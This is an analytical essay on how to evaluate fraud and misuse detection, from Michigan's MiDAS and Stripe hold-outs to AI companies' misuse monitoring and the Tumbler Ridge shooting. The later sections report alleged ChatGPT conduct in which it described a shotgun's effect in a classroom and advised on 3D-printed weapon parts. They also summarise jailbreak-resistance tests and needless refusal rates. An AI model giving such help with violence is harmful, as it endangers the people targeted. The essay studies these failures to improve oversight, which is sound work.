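The certified savings figures are by far the smallest. Real growth explains part of the gap, since fraudsters now submit huge bills in short bursts and the newer totals cover many more programmes. But when auditors last examined the system's savings in detail, they cut the contractors' figure by more than three-quarters, and the newer totals may also shrink under a similar audit.

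### Wrong flags in Michigan

None of these totals subtracts the cost to people wrongly accused of fraud. That cost can be large, as Michigan found after its unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS in October 2013. The software compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers had reported, and it often spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over every week. Someone who earned $6,000 by the end of February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March appeared to have earned about $460 a week while claiming.

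The software then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus interest and a penalty of four times the amount. It took money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some went bankrupt.

After a federal lawsuit, the agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the first two years.

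| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Roughly 44,000 findings were wrong. The 93% error rate often cited in news reports comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 automated findings. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the process still wrongly accused people 44% of the time, which is far too often. The state refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

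Michigan's fraud detection software looked successful in the state's accounts because the fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $150 million in a few years. Under the agency's rules, a false fraud finding over $2,000 in benefits led to a demand for $10,000 before interest. An evaluator who counted demands as savings would therefore have given the software a higher rating for accusing more innocent people.

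Medicare's system is much safer because a contractor has to investigate before CMS acts on a lead. But most of the investigations it started in fiscal year 2016 led to no action, and the published return leaves out providers' costs from these investigations. A payment suspension also begins before anyone has proved fraud, and a small clinic may not survive months without income. Morgan Lewis' *CMS Announces Sweeping Anti-Healthcare Fraud Initiatives* (2026) warns that CMS's habit of stopping payments before asking questions could disrupt honest providers. The risk is real, although Morgan Lewis is a law firm and may have clients among those providers.

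In a Medicare trial that began in 2026, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. CMS will reward them for reducing unnecessary spending, according to MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare. The companies therefore have a direct interest in how savings are counted. If a company wrongly refuses a treatment and the patient gives up, the refusal could look like a saving.

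### Banks' reports of suspicious activity

Banks run the largest flagging operation of this kind. American law requires them to report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit to help investigators find money laundering and the crimes behind it. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023.

Investigators visibly use only a small share of the reports that banks file. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. At the typical bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The banks want lighter rules, so they have an interest in a low number. The 4% figure also excludes cases in which an agent searched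 the government's database and never contacted the bank.

Authorities recover very little criminal money. In 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. The United Nations had earlier estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze around 0.2% of laundered money. Nobody knows the total amount of criminal money, so these percentages are rough. They also cover all police work, so bank reports can account for only part of the money recovered.

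Reporting also harms some innocent customers. A bank that has reported someone several times may close the account to protect itself. The law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the reports, so the customer has no chance to correct a mistake.

### Deterrence and later use

Defenders of these systems say that such figures miss much of the benefit. In its reply to the auditors, CMS said that the Fraud Prevention System has a "sentinel effect", meaning that providers behave better when they know someone is watching, and that it had helped CMS, its contractors and law enforcement work more closely together. Banks' reports may likewise push criminals towards slower and more expensive ways of moving money. If so, the share of money that police recover is a poor measure of the benefit, because it leaves out the crime that the reports deter.

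But this argument, like the burglar-alarm defence of the phone records programme, could justify almost any system, however few results it has. Any estimate of deterrence would also have to subtract fraud that only moved elsewhere.

There is more evidence that the reports are useful later. A report that nobody reads this year may help investigators trace a suspect's accounts in five years. The US tax agency's criminal investigators have said that banks or other firms had filed a report connected with the main suspect in nearly nine in ten of the cases they recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. That figure includes routine reports of large cash payments, of which there are about 20 million a year, so the database must also include many law-abiding business owners. To judge what the reports add, an evaluator would need to know how many similar people who were not suspects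 also appear in the database, and how often a report changed what the investigators did.

Some deterrent effects are easy to test. In 2025 CMS wrote to providers who seemed to be billing far too much for skin substitutes, which are used to treat wounds. In its annual report, CMS credits the letters with large falls in suspect claims. But it had picked these providers for their unusually high billing, which might have fallen anyway, and some were also under investigation. CMS could have measured the effect of the letters by writing at first to only half of the providers, chosen at random.

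## Fraud detection tested on random samples

Payment companies can use random selection in much the same way to find out how often they block honest customers. They can't learn this from the blocked payments, because a company usually hears about fraud weeks later, when the cardholder disputes an unfamiliar purchase on a statement. If the company blocks the payment, there is no purchase to dispute, and its records don't show whether the customer was honest. This is the selective labels problem again. Tocker (2022) points out in *Virtual Control Group*, a paper from Meta, that it prevents a company from monitoring its false positive rate directly.

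### Letting some suspicious payments through

In a hold-out, a company lets a random sample of flagged payments through to estimate how many of the rest are fraud. Suppose it flags 10,000 payments in a month, lets a random 500 (5%) through and blocks the other 9,500. Two months later, cardholders have disputed 300 of the 500 as fraud, so the estimated precision is 60%. Because the 500 were chosen at random, the blocked payments should be similar. About 5,700 of them were probably fraud, and the other 3,800 probably came from honest customers.

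A different draw would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* payments is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

which here is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side, from 56% to 64%, which means between about 5,300 and 6,100 frauds among the blocked payments. To halve the error, the company would have to let four times as many payments through.

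The company can also estimate recall from the hold-out. Each flagged payment let through represents 20 flagged payments, so the 300 frauds among them represent 6,000. The company already knows about the frauds it failed to flag, because cardholders dispute those too. If it missed 1,000 frauds, recall is 6,000 ÷ 7,000, or 86%.

This test comes close to measuring prevented harm because the payments let through still face checks by the customer's own bank, so the 300 frauds exclude any the bank would have stopped. At £100 per fraud, the company prevented losses of about £570,000 that month, while the test let through £30,000 of fraud. The estimate doesn't account for fraud that moved to shops using another company.

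### How Stripe chooses the payments

In his 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, a manager at the payment company Stripe, described how the company trains a new fraud model when the old one has been blocking payments. In his example, a model trained at the end of 2013 blocks every payment with a risk score above 50. A year later, engineers train a replacement in the same way, and it performs much worse. The old model has been blocking fraud all year, so much of the fraud is missing from the new model's training data. Manapat thought the drop was too large to be explained by thieves changing their methods. Letting 5% of the high-scoring payments through, and counting each of them 20 times in training, makes up for the missing cases.

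But letting the same share of payments through at every score wastes money. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through costs the company money and teaches it little, while one with a score of 51 could easily be honest. Stripe therefore let through more payments near the threshold and very few at the top, and weighted each one by 1 divided by its chance of getting through. The table shows the effect on the made-up company if half of its flagged payments are borderline.

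| | Flagged | Share that is fraud | Let through at 5% for all | Let through mostly near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 5,000 | 30% | 250 (75 frauds) | 400 (120 frauds) |
| Very suspicious | 5,000 | 90% | 250 (225 frauds) | 100 (90 frauds) |
| Total | 10,000 | 60% | 500 (300 frauds) | 500 (210 frauds) |

The company lets through 30% less fraud, and the margin of error stays at about four percentage points. It can also use the same 500 payments to test a higher threshold or a new model, because it knows each payment's outcome and weight.

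Manapat said that Stripe's first running estimates of precision and recall fluctuated wildly. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through counts as 10,000 payments when it does, so a single one can change the result. Another problem is that payments aren't independent, since a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat's solution was to make one random choice for the whole checkout session and then allow or block every attempt in it.

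*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), a research agenda, suggests favouring payments where a mistake would be cheap or the model is unsure when choosing which to let through as a test. This lowers the cost of testing further, but a company that never lets a £5,000 payment through learns nothing about payments of that size.

A company with a very low false positive rate still needs these tests. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the company's software wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Since those two rates are about equal, roughly half of the blocked payments would be legitimate even if the software caught every fraud.

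Tocker wanted to avoid both hold-outs, which let criminals in, and manual review, which takes a lot of staff time and gives very unreliable answers. He used a statistical model to estimate how much of the blocked activity was fraud, and reported that its errors were acceptable in several uses. A company that adopts such a method should probably still run an occasional hold-out, because blocked payments may differ from allowed ones in ways its data don't record.

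Insurers have the opposite gap in their data, since they learn the truth only about the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated chance of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims a day, and its model estimates a 30% chance of fraud for one claim and 5% for each of the others. The insurer would pick the top claim 40% of the time and each of the others about 7% of the time. It would waste some investigations, but it would find out whether its 5% estimates were right.

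### Random tax audits

A tax authority has to audit a return to learn whether it was honest, because no victim reports a false return the way a cardholder reports a fraudulent payment. If the authority audits only suspicious returns, it can't tell how much cheating there is among the rest.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, picks returns at random within each group, and weights the results to represent the whole country. Examiners check each return almost line by line, and the IRS uses the results to estimate how common underpayment is and how much tax goes unpaid in total. It also uses these audits, rather than its ordinary ones, to train the formula that helps select returns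 for ordinary audits, which avoids the feedback loop found in police data.

Critics say that random audits burden honest taxpayers and miss known cheats. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested how much the agency loses by choosing at random. They treated the returns randomly audited from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the right answer for every return. In each simulated year, a selection method picked 600 of more than 10,000 returns and got the audit results a year later. It also had to estimate the average underpayment. The table shows the results over 20 runs. Bias is the estimate's average error, and variation is the standard deviation between runs.

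| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Bias | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7m | 53% | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Model's top picks | $43.6m | 37% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Top picks plus 10% at random | $41.3m | 38% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| Lottery weighted towards risky returns | $40.5m | 38% | 0.6% | 24.5% |

Auditing the model's top picks found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random audits and affected fewer honest taxpayers, but it gave a biased estimate of unpaid tax across the whole population. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random removed most of the bias and reduced the unpaid tax found by only 5%. The weighted lottery removed nearly all of the bias, although a single estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter. In any one run, combining the top picks with some random audits would usually have given the most accurate estimate.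 Henderson and colleagues still think biased estimates are unacceptable for many public agencies, because US government guidelines have called for statistically valid figures. Their case is strongest where nobody can check the size of the bias, as would be true outside a simulation.

Random selection doesn't correct for cheating that examiners miss. The IRS adjusts for this statistically, which nearly doubles its estimate of the tax that individuals failed to report, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. GAO found that the IRS hadn't analysed the causes of this undetected cheating.

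The sample will matter more as the IRS relies more on software. In its March 2026 count, GAO found 126 IRS uses of AI in development or operation, up from 10 in August 2022, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

A model can beat random selection and still do worse than experienced staff. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes an experiment in Senegal in which tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm chose, and those audits detected 47% less evasion than the ones inspectors chose. In another version of the paper, the gaps are 18 points and 89%. Both versions favour the inspectors, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Part of it may reflect how hard inspectors worked on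 cases they hadn't picked.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to an investigator, who can ask for bank statements or visit the person's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city built software called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year.

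The model scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned only from people someone had already suspected. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, found in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

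The city first tested the model on 11 months of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

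The result also depended on the definition of fairness. In Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model, 18% of non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, compared with 14% of Dutch applicants. But 40% of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33% of those on non-Dutch applicants. A city generally can't equalise both measures if the groups have different rates of real errors. Amsterdam chose to equalise the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In training, it then gave less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants with real errors and more to those of Western applicants with real errors. In tests, this removed most of the gap.

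In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The journalists reported that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at picking applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. According to the city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

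The accounts differ this much partly because the pilot had no clear comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a comparison impossible, while the Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register may explain the conflict. It describes staff checking each application that the software had flagged. Staff who already know that an application was flagged can't provide an independent comparison.

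The pilot was also too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 200 people, from equal numbers of male and female applicants. A 22% gap would mean about 110 women and 90 men, which could easily happen by chance. Even a randomized trial would have given an imprecise comparison of the model with caseworkers. If the city had randomly assigned 800 applications to each, and each had flagged 7%, there would have been 56 flags on each side. The margin of error on the difference in precision would have been about 18 percentage points.

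In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the responsible city official, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too. The decision was defensible, since the city would have been responsible for any harm the software did, but the pilot doesn't show that the software was less fair than the caseworkers it replaced.

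Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher on fairness in algorithms, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it happens. If so, cities have good reason to run longer tests like Amsterdam's first, in which a wrong flag did not harm the applicant.

### What makes a system testable

Card fraud is the easiest of these threats to evaluate because it is so common. The made-up company found 300 frauds in a sample of 500 payments from a single month, while Amsterdam had 1,600 applications in its whole pilot. The German police who withheld burglary alerts at random also ran a hold-out test, but with far fewer cases.

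Card fraud is also quick and cheap to confirm. Stripe left the checking to cardholders and waited about 60 days for them to dispute payments. A tax authority has to pay an examiner and wait about a year. A welfare office depends on an investigator's opinion of what counts as an error, and Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

Each missed case does little harm, and someone can repay the loss. Manapat suggested that a company could set a budget for losses from fraud it deliberately lets through, such as $10,000 a month, and spend it where it would learn the most. The retailer usually loses the money when a customer disputes a payment, so a payment company that runs a hold-out ought to cover the loss itself.

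## What AI companies' reports on misuse show

Cardholders usually complain when a bank misses a fraudulent payment. But an AI company may never find out that it missed a user who was writing malware or planning an attack, because the victims rarely know that a chatbot was involved. Outsiders can't sample the conversations to look for missed cases, so they learn about AI misuse monitoring mainly from companies' reports of their own successes and from a few cases that have reached the news or the courts.

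### From a classifier to a ban or a referral

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on users' requests and on the answers of its model Claude, either before an answer reaches the user or afterwards. OpenAI also uses models that reason about the content, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files by a digital fingerprint. A check that runs before an answer is sent can block it. The model may also refuse a request without a classifier.

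Single messages often look innocent, so the companies also examine whole accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to get around European trade controls. He made ordinary requests, such as price enquiries and supplier searches. Another customer, a Chinese app studio, ran dating apps on which Claude posed as thousands of people. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that it was deceiving its users for money. Investigators use software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find such patterns.

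People then investigate. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators get leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. They try to establish who is behind the activity, and ban the accounts. OpenAI lets users appeal against a ban, but its description of the process doesn't include the number of successful appeals, which would give a minimum for how many bans were wrong.

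Unlike a refusal or a ban, a referral to the police brings in someone who can visit the person, search a house or make an arrest. It also does the most damage of the three if the company is wrong.

### Cases by stage

The companies publish their most notable finds in threat reports. OpenAI began its series in 2024. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) has eight case studies, including four on covert influence campaigns and three on scams.

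In June 2025, OpenAI reported banning a hacker who was using its models to develop malware called ScopeCreep. It said the hacker's use of its models gave it the chance to spot the malware in what looked like its early stages. The security website CISO2CISO quotes OpenAI's view that quick reporting, and partners who took down the malicious code, may have limited the damage.

ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But the same person asked for edits to status reports on a wider set of covert operations. The refusal denied this larger effort one tool but probably didn't stop it.

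In November 2025, Google's security researchers described PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code. They judged that it couldn't yet break into a victim's network, and Google disabled the assets connected to it.

The table sets these cases beside some of Anthropic's.

| Stage when found | Case | Who noticed first | Response | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
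| Planning | Campaign against Japan's prime minister | OpenAI | Refusal | Other covert operations already under way |
| Planning | Funding bid for risky virus research | Anthropic | Block, then bans | None known |
| Development | ScopeCreep malware | OpenAI | Bans, code taken down | Probably limited |
| Development | PROMPTFLUX malware | Google | Assets disabled | None known |
| Pilot | Software for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Anthropic | Ban | None found |
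| Running | Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | OpenAI, which tipped off Anthropic | Ban | No real audience |
| Running | About 70 fake news sites | Anthropic | Ban | At least 8,913 articles, few readers |
| Running | Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Outside researchers | Ban | Daily broadcasts |
| Running | Deceptive dating apps | Anthropic | Bans | At least 25,000 people in two weeks |
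| Running | Data theft and extortion | Anthropic | Bans, help for victims | Over a terabyte stolen from one company |

When a company steps in early, nobody can say how much harm would have followed, because an operation stopped at the planning stage leaves no victims to count. Harm is certain only in cases where the company stepped in late. The cases with the best claim to prevention are therefore the hardest to prove, though this isn't entirely the companies' fault.

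Anthropic argues that it can catch influence campaigns earlier than a social network can, because it sees people planning them and writing the material. Its cases only partly support this, since all nine campaigns it describes had already published something. It rates their spread on a six-step scale, where step one means the content stayed within one community on one platform. Of the eight rated campaigns, one reached step one, three step two, three step three and one step four. Most of the material attracted few real readers. Anthropic's bans may have kept the readership small, or the campaigns might have stayed obscure anyway.

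Hacking leaves much less time to intervene. At the start of 2025 Google found that government-backed hackers were using Gemini to work faster but weren't gaining new abilities from it. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing thefts in which AI agents did nearly all the work, including one that took data belonging to about 200 organisations from a single software provider. In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A human reviewer who opened the case the next morning would have been too late to stop either. The bans could still have prevented later thefts by the same people.

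### Bans, misses and missing comparisons

A ban prevents harm only if the banned person doesn't come back, and several did. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models.

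Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network behind them and informed governments and other AI companies. The platform's operator returned within days. The research also advanced, and Claude gave editorial help with some of the resulting documents. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and such work can lead to vaccines. It is therefore unclear whether there was a harm to prevent and whether the block prevented it.

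Anthropic learned of the Kenyan campaign when OpenAI told it about users who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. This is evidence that banned users come back and that companies catch more misuse when they share information. Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence campaigns it reported. It learned of the other two from OpenAI and from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, so its own detection had apparently missed activity that others could see. Two cases are too few to estimate how much else it missed.

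OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes banned accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. The bans still added something, because a security firm can't close a ChatGPT account.

How much a ban prevents depends on how much the operation needed the model. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America. Much of its published work came from local people who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation, and they could continue without ChatGPT.

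The harm from misuse is sometimes hard to define. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated social media comments claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. The accounts were deceptive, but many Americans sincerely make the same argument, and it would be difficult to measure how much a few more comments changed the debate.

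Threat reports show that criminals and governments misuse AI models and that companies sometimes detect the misuse. The reports often include details that others can check, such as website addresses and the names of front companies. In one case, Anthropic's findings matched what journalists had reported about a surveillance company three years earlier. The reports can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so a rise in their number or seriousness might reflect more misuse, better detection or a different choice of cases.

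Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce the models' ability to help with it. The safeguards may well deter or stop hackers, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if its detection had failed.

### Published accuracy figures

A reader can't calculate recall or a false positive rate from a list of detected misuse cases. The clearest published figures for these rates come from tests of classifiers that block dangerous information about weapons.

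Anthropic researchers tested such classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), using 10,000 artificial prompts designed to trick Claude into giving forbidden answers. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them, so the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attempts that would otherwise have worked.

They also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations. If nearly all of those conversations were harmless, this is close to a false positive rate, or about 3,800 needless refusals per million conversations. A wrong refusal does a user little harm, so a company can tolerate many more wrong refusals than wrong bans or referrals.

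In April 2025, OpenAI published a recall figure in the system card, or safety report, for its o3 and o4-mini models. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological information and had marked 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI ran its monitor on these, and the monitor missed four, for a recall of 98.7%. With a sample this size, chance could move the figure by only a few percentage points.

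The larger uncertainty is whether real misuse resembles the tests. Both test sets contain only attempts that testers wrote or software generated, so neither measures recall in real use. OpenAI pointed out that its figure doesn't account for people who try something new after being blocked.

A classifier can also work as its designers intended and still miss something dangerous. Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from recreating known weapons. In two of Anthropic's 2026 cases, scientists used Claude for research on venoms and toxins that could produce either medicines or poisons, and the classifier let most of the work through by design. Neither case would count as an error in a recall test. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intentions in such fields, and that the most advanced biological abilities can safely be offered only to vetted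 users.

Checking a user's institution also has limits. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

These figures also provide little evidence about threats of violence. A question about making a weapon is dangerous because of the information in the answer, and a classifier can learn to recognise that information. But a person who describes a shooting may be writing a novel, expressing anger or making a plan, and the words may be much the same in each case.

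### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then attacked the nearby secondary school. According to The Republic, the victims included a teaching assistant and five pupils aged 12 to 13. She killed eight people in all, and then herself.

OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account eight months before the attack, but decided not to refer her to the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Its automated review had flagged posts about gun violence scenarios, and employees considered alerting the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices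 the town, only after the attack.

OpenAI banned the account without a referral, so it lost track of a user who worried its staff, and nobody else learned that there was a reason to watch her. O'Leary told the Canadian government that the company had a system for recognising banned users who returned, but it missed her second account, which OpenAI passed to the police after the attack.

Later press reports suggest that the conversations were worse than posts about violent scenarios. A September 2026 article reported an alleged exchange in which ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). In November, another report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on 3D-printed weapons accessories and taken part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the shooting (Joveski,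 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If any of this happened on the second account, OpenAI missed the dangerous conversations as well as the returning user, and ChatGPT failed to refuse.

Who decided against calling the police is also disputed. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September, alleging that the review team had recommended a referral and that the company's leaders had rejected it (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If that is true, the software and the reviewers both worked as they should have, and better detection would have made no difference. No court had tested the allegation when the province sued. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia.

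The province says in its lawsuit that one phone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, since officers might have visited the shooter, looked for guns or spoken to her family. But the police already knew something about her from earlier mental health contacts, as in several of the terrorism cases, and the referral would have reached them eight months before the attack. Whether it would have changed anything depends on how alarming the conversations were and on what officers did with earlier warnings.

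The best evidence on the first point is the chat history, which OpenAI has refused to give to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents related to the shooting, and OpenAI is challenging the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

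### The lower threshold for calling the police

OpenAI began revising its referral rules some months before the shooting, with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and policing. Under the looser criteria, a case can qualify for referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack.

OpenAI says it would now refer the shooter's account to the police. That is probably true, but it is a weak test of the new criteria, because everyone making the judgement knows what she went on to do. A better test would mix her file with those of other users who had written about violence and give them all to reviewers who didn't know which was hers. If they referred her along with nearly everyone else, the new criteria would have caught her only by also referring many harmless users to the police.

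New criteria also don't affect old cases unless the company reopens them. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the earlier rules. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to reassess, for referral to the RCMP, every message it had flagged in the past year.

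Besides finding missed threats, such a review would show how many other users had looked as worrying as the shooter did in June 2025. The police could check how many of those users had gone on to hurt someone. Because OpenAI hadn't reported most of them, this would be close to a hold-out on violent threats.

Little else is known about the effects of the new rules. OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to police in the third quarter of 2026, but that total doesn't show how many it would also have referred under the old criteria. The known arrests don't show what the change achieved either. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI had said whom he would kill, and the woman whose chat Anthropic reported had allegedly threatened a particular sheriff's office, so the companies could have referred both under a strict rule.

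A looser rule would also catch cases in which the user hasn't said whom they would attack, how or when. The evidence of danger in these cases is usually weaker, so a larger share of the referrals will concern people who would never have hurt anyone. Some of those people will get a short visit from an officer. Others could spend weeks in custody. If the accusation against the Brazilian farmer is wrong, his 54 days in custody are an example.

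To judge whether the tradeoff is worthwhile, OpenAI would have to count the referrals it made only because of the new criteria, and the police would have to tell the company what they found in each case.

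## How the evidence bears on monitoring for AI misuse

Counting OpenAI's extra referrals would only partly answer the question. AI companies have published little about how many of their users plan violence, what share of them the software flags, or how many harmless users it also flags. Calculations using assumed figures can at least show which of these unknowns matter most.

### A billion users and a thousand plots

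Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them plan serious violence in a given year. Over that year, monitoring software flags 90% of the planners and one in 10,000 harmless users. All of these figures are assumptions, and the two about the software are generous. The software would flag 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless users, so fewer than 1% of the users it flags would be planning violence.

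Staff then read the flagged conversations. If they uphold 80% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, 720 planners and 1,000 harmless people remain, and precision rises to 42%. At ten minutes a case, the review would take about ten people working for a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harmless users flagged | Planners left after review | Harmless users left after review | Precision after review |
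|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 720 | 1,000 | 42% |
| Recall of 99% | 100,000 | 792 | 1,000 | 44% |
| False positive rate of 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |
| False positive rate of 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Only 100 planners | 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Reviewers uphold 10% of false flags | 100,000 | 720 | 10,000 | 7% |

Better recall barely changes the precision, but a tenfold change in the false positive rate, the number of planners or the reviewers' error rate changes it greatly. The company can't choose the number of planners. The false positive rate matters more than the reviewers' error rate because it also determines the reviewers' workload. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 100 reviewers instead of ten.

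One false flag per 10,000 users a year is also hard to achieve because the software screens every conversation. If each user has 100 conversations a year and the software's mistakes are independent, it can wrongly flag only about one conversation in a million. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag about ten million harmless users a year. The real number would be lower because the software would flag some people repeatedly, such as crime novelists.

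Published tests of misuse detectors show much higher false positive rates than these. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reports a rate of 10.6% for Mistral Large, a general-purpose model used as a detector. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors at a false positive rate of up to 10%, and noted that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. Their harmless transcripts included close counterparts of the harmful ones, so the same monitors would probably have a lower false positive rate on ordinary conversations. But that rate would have to fall a thousandfold from 10% to reach even the 1 in 10,000 assumed here.

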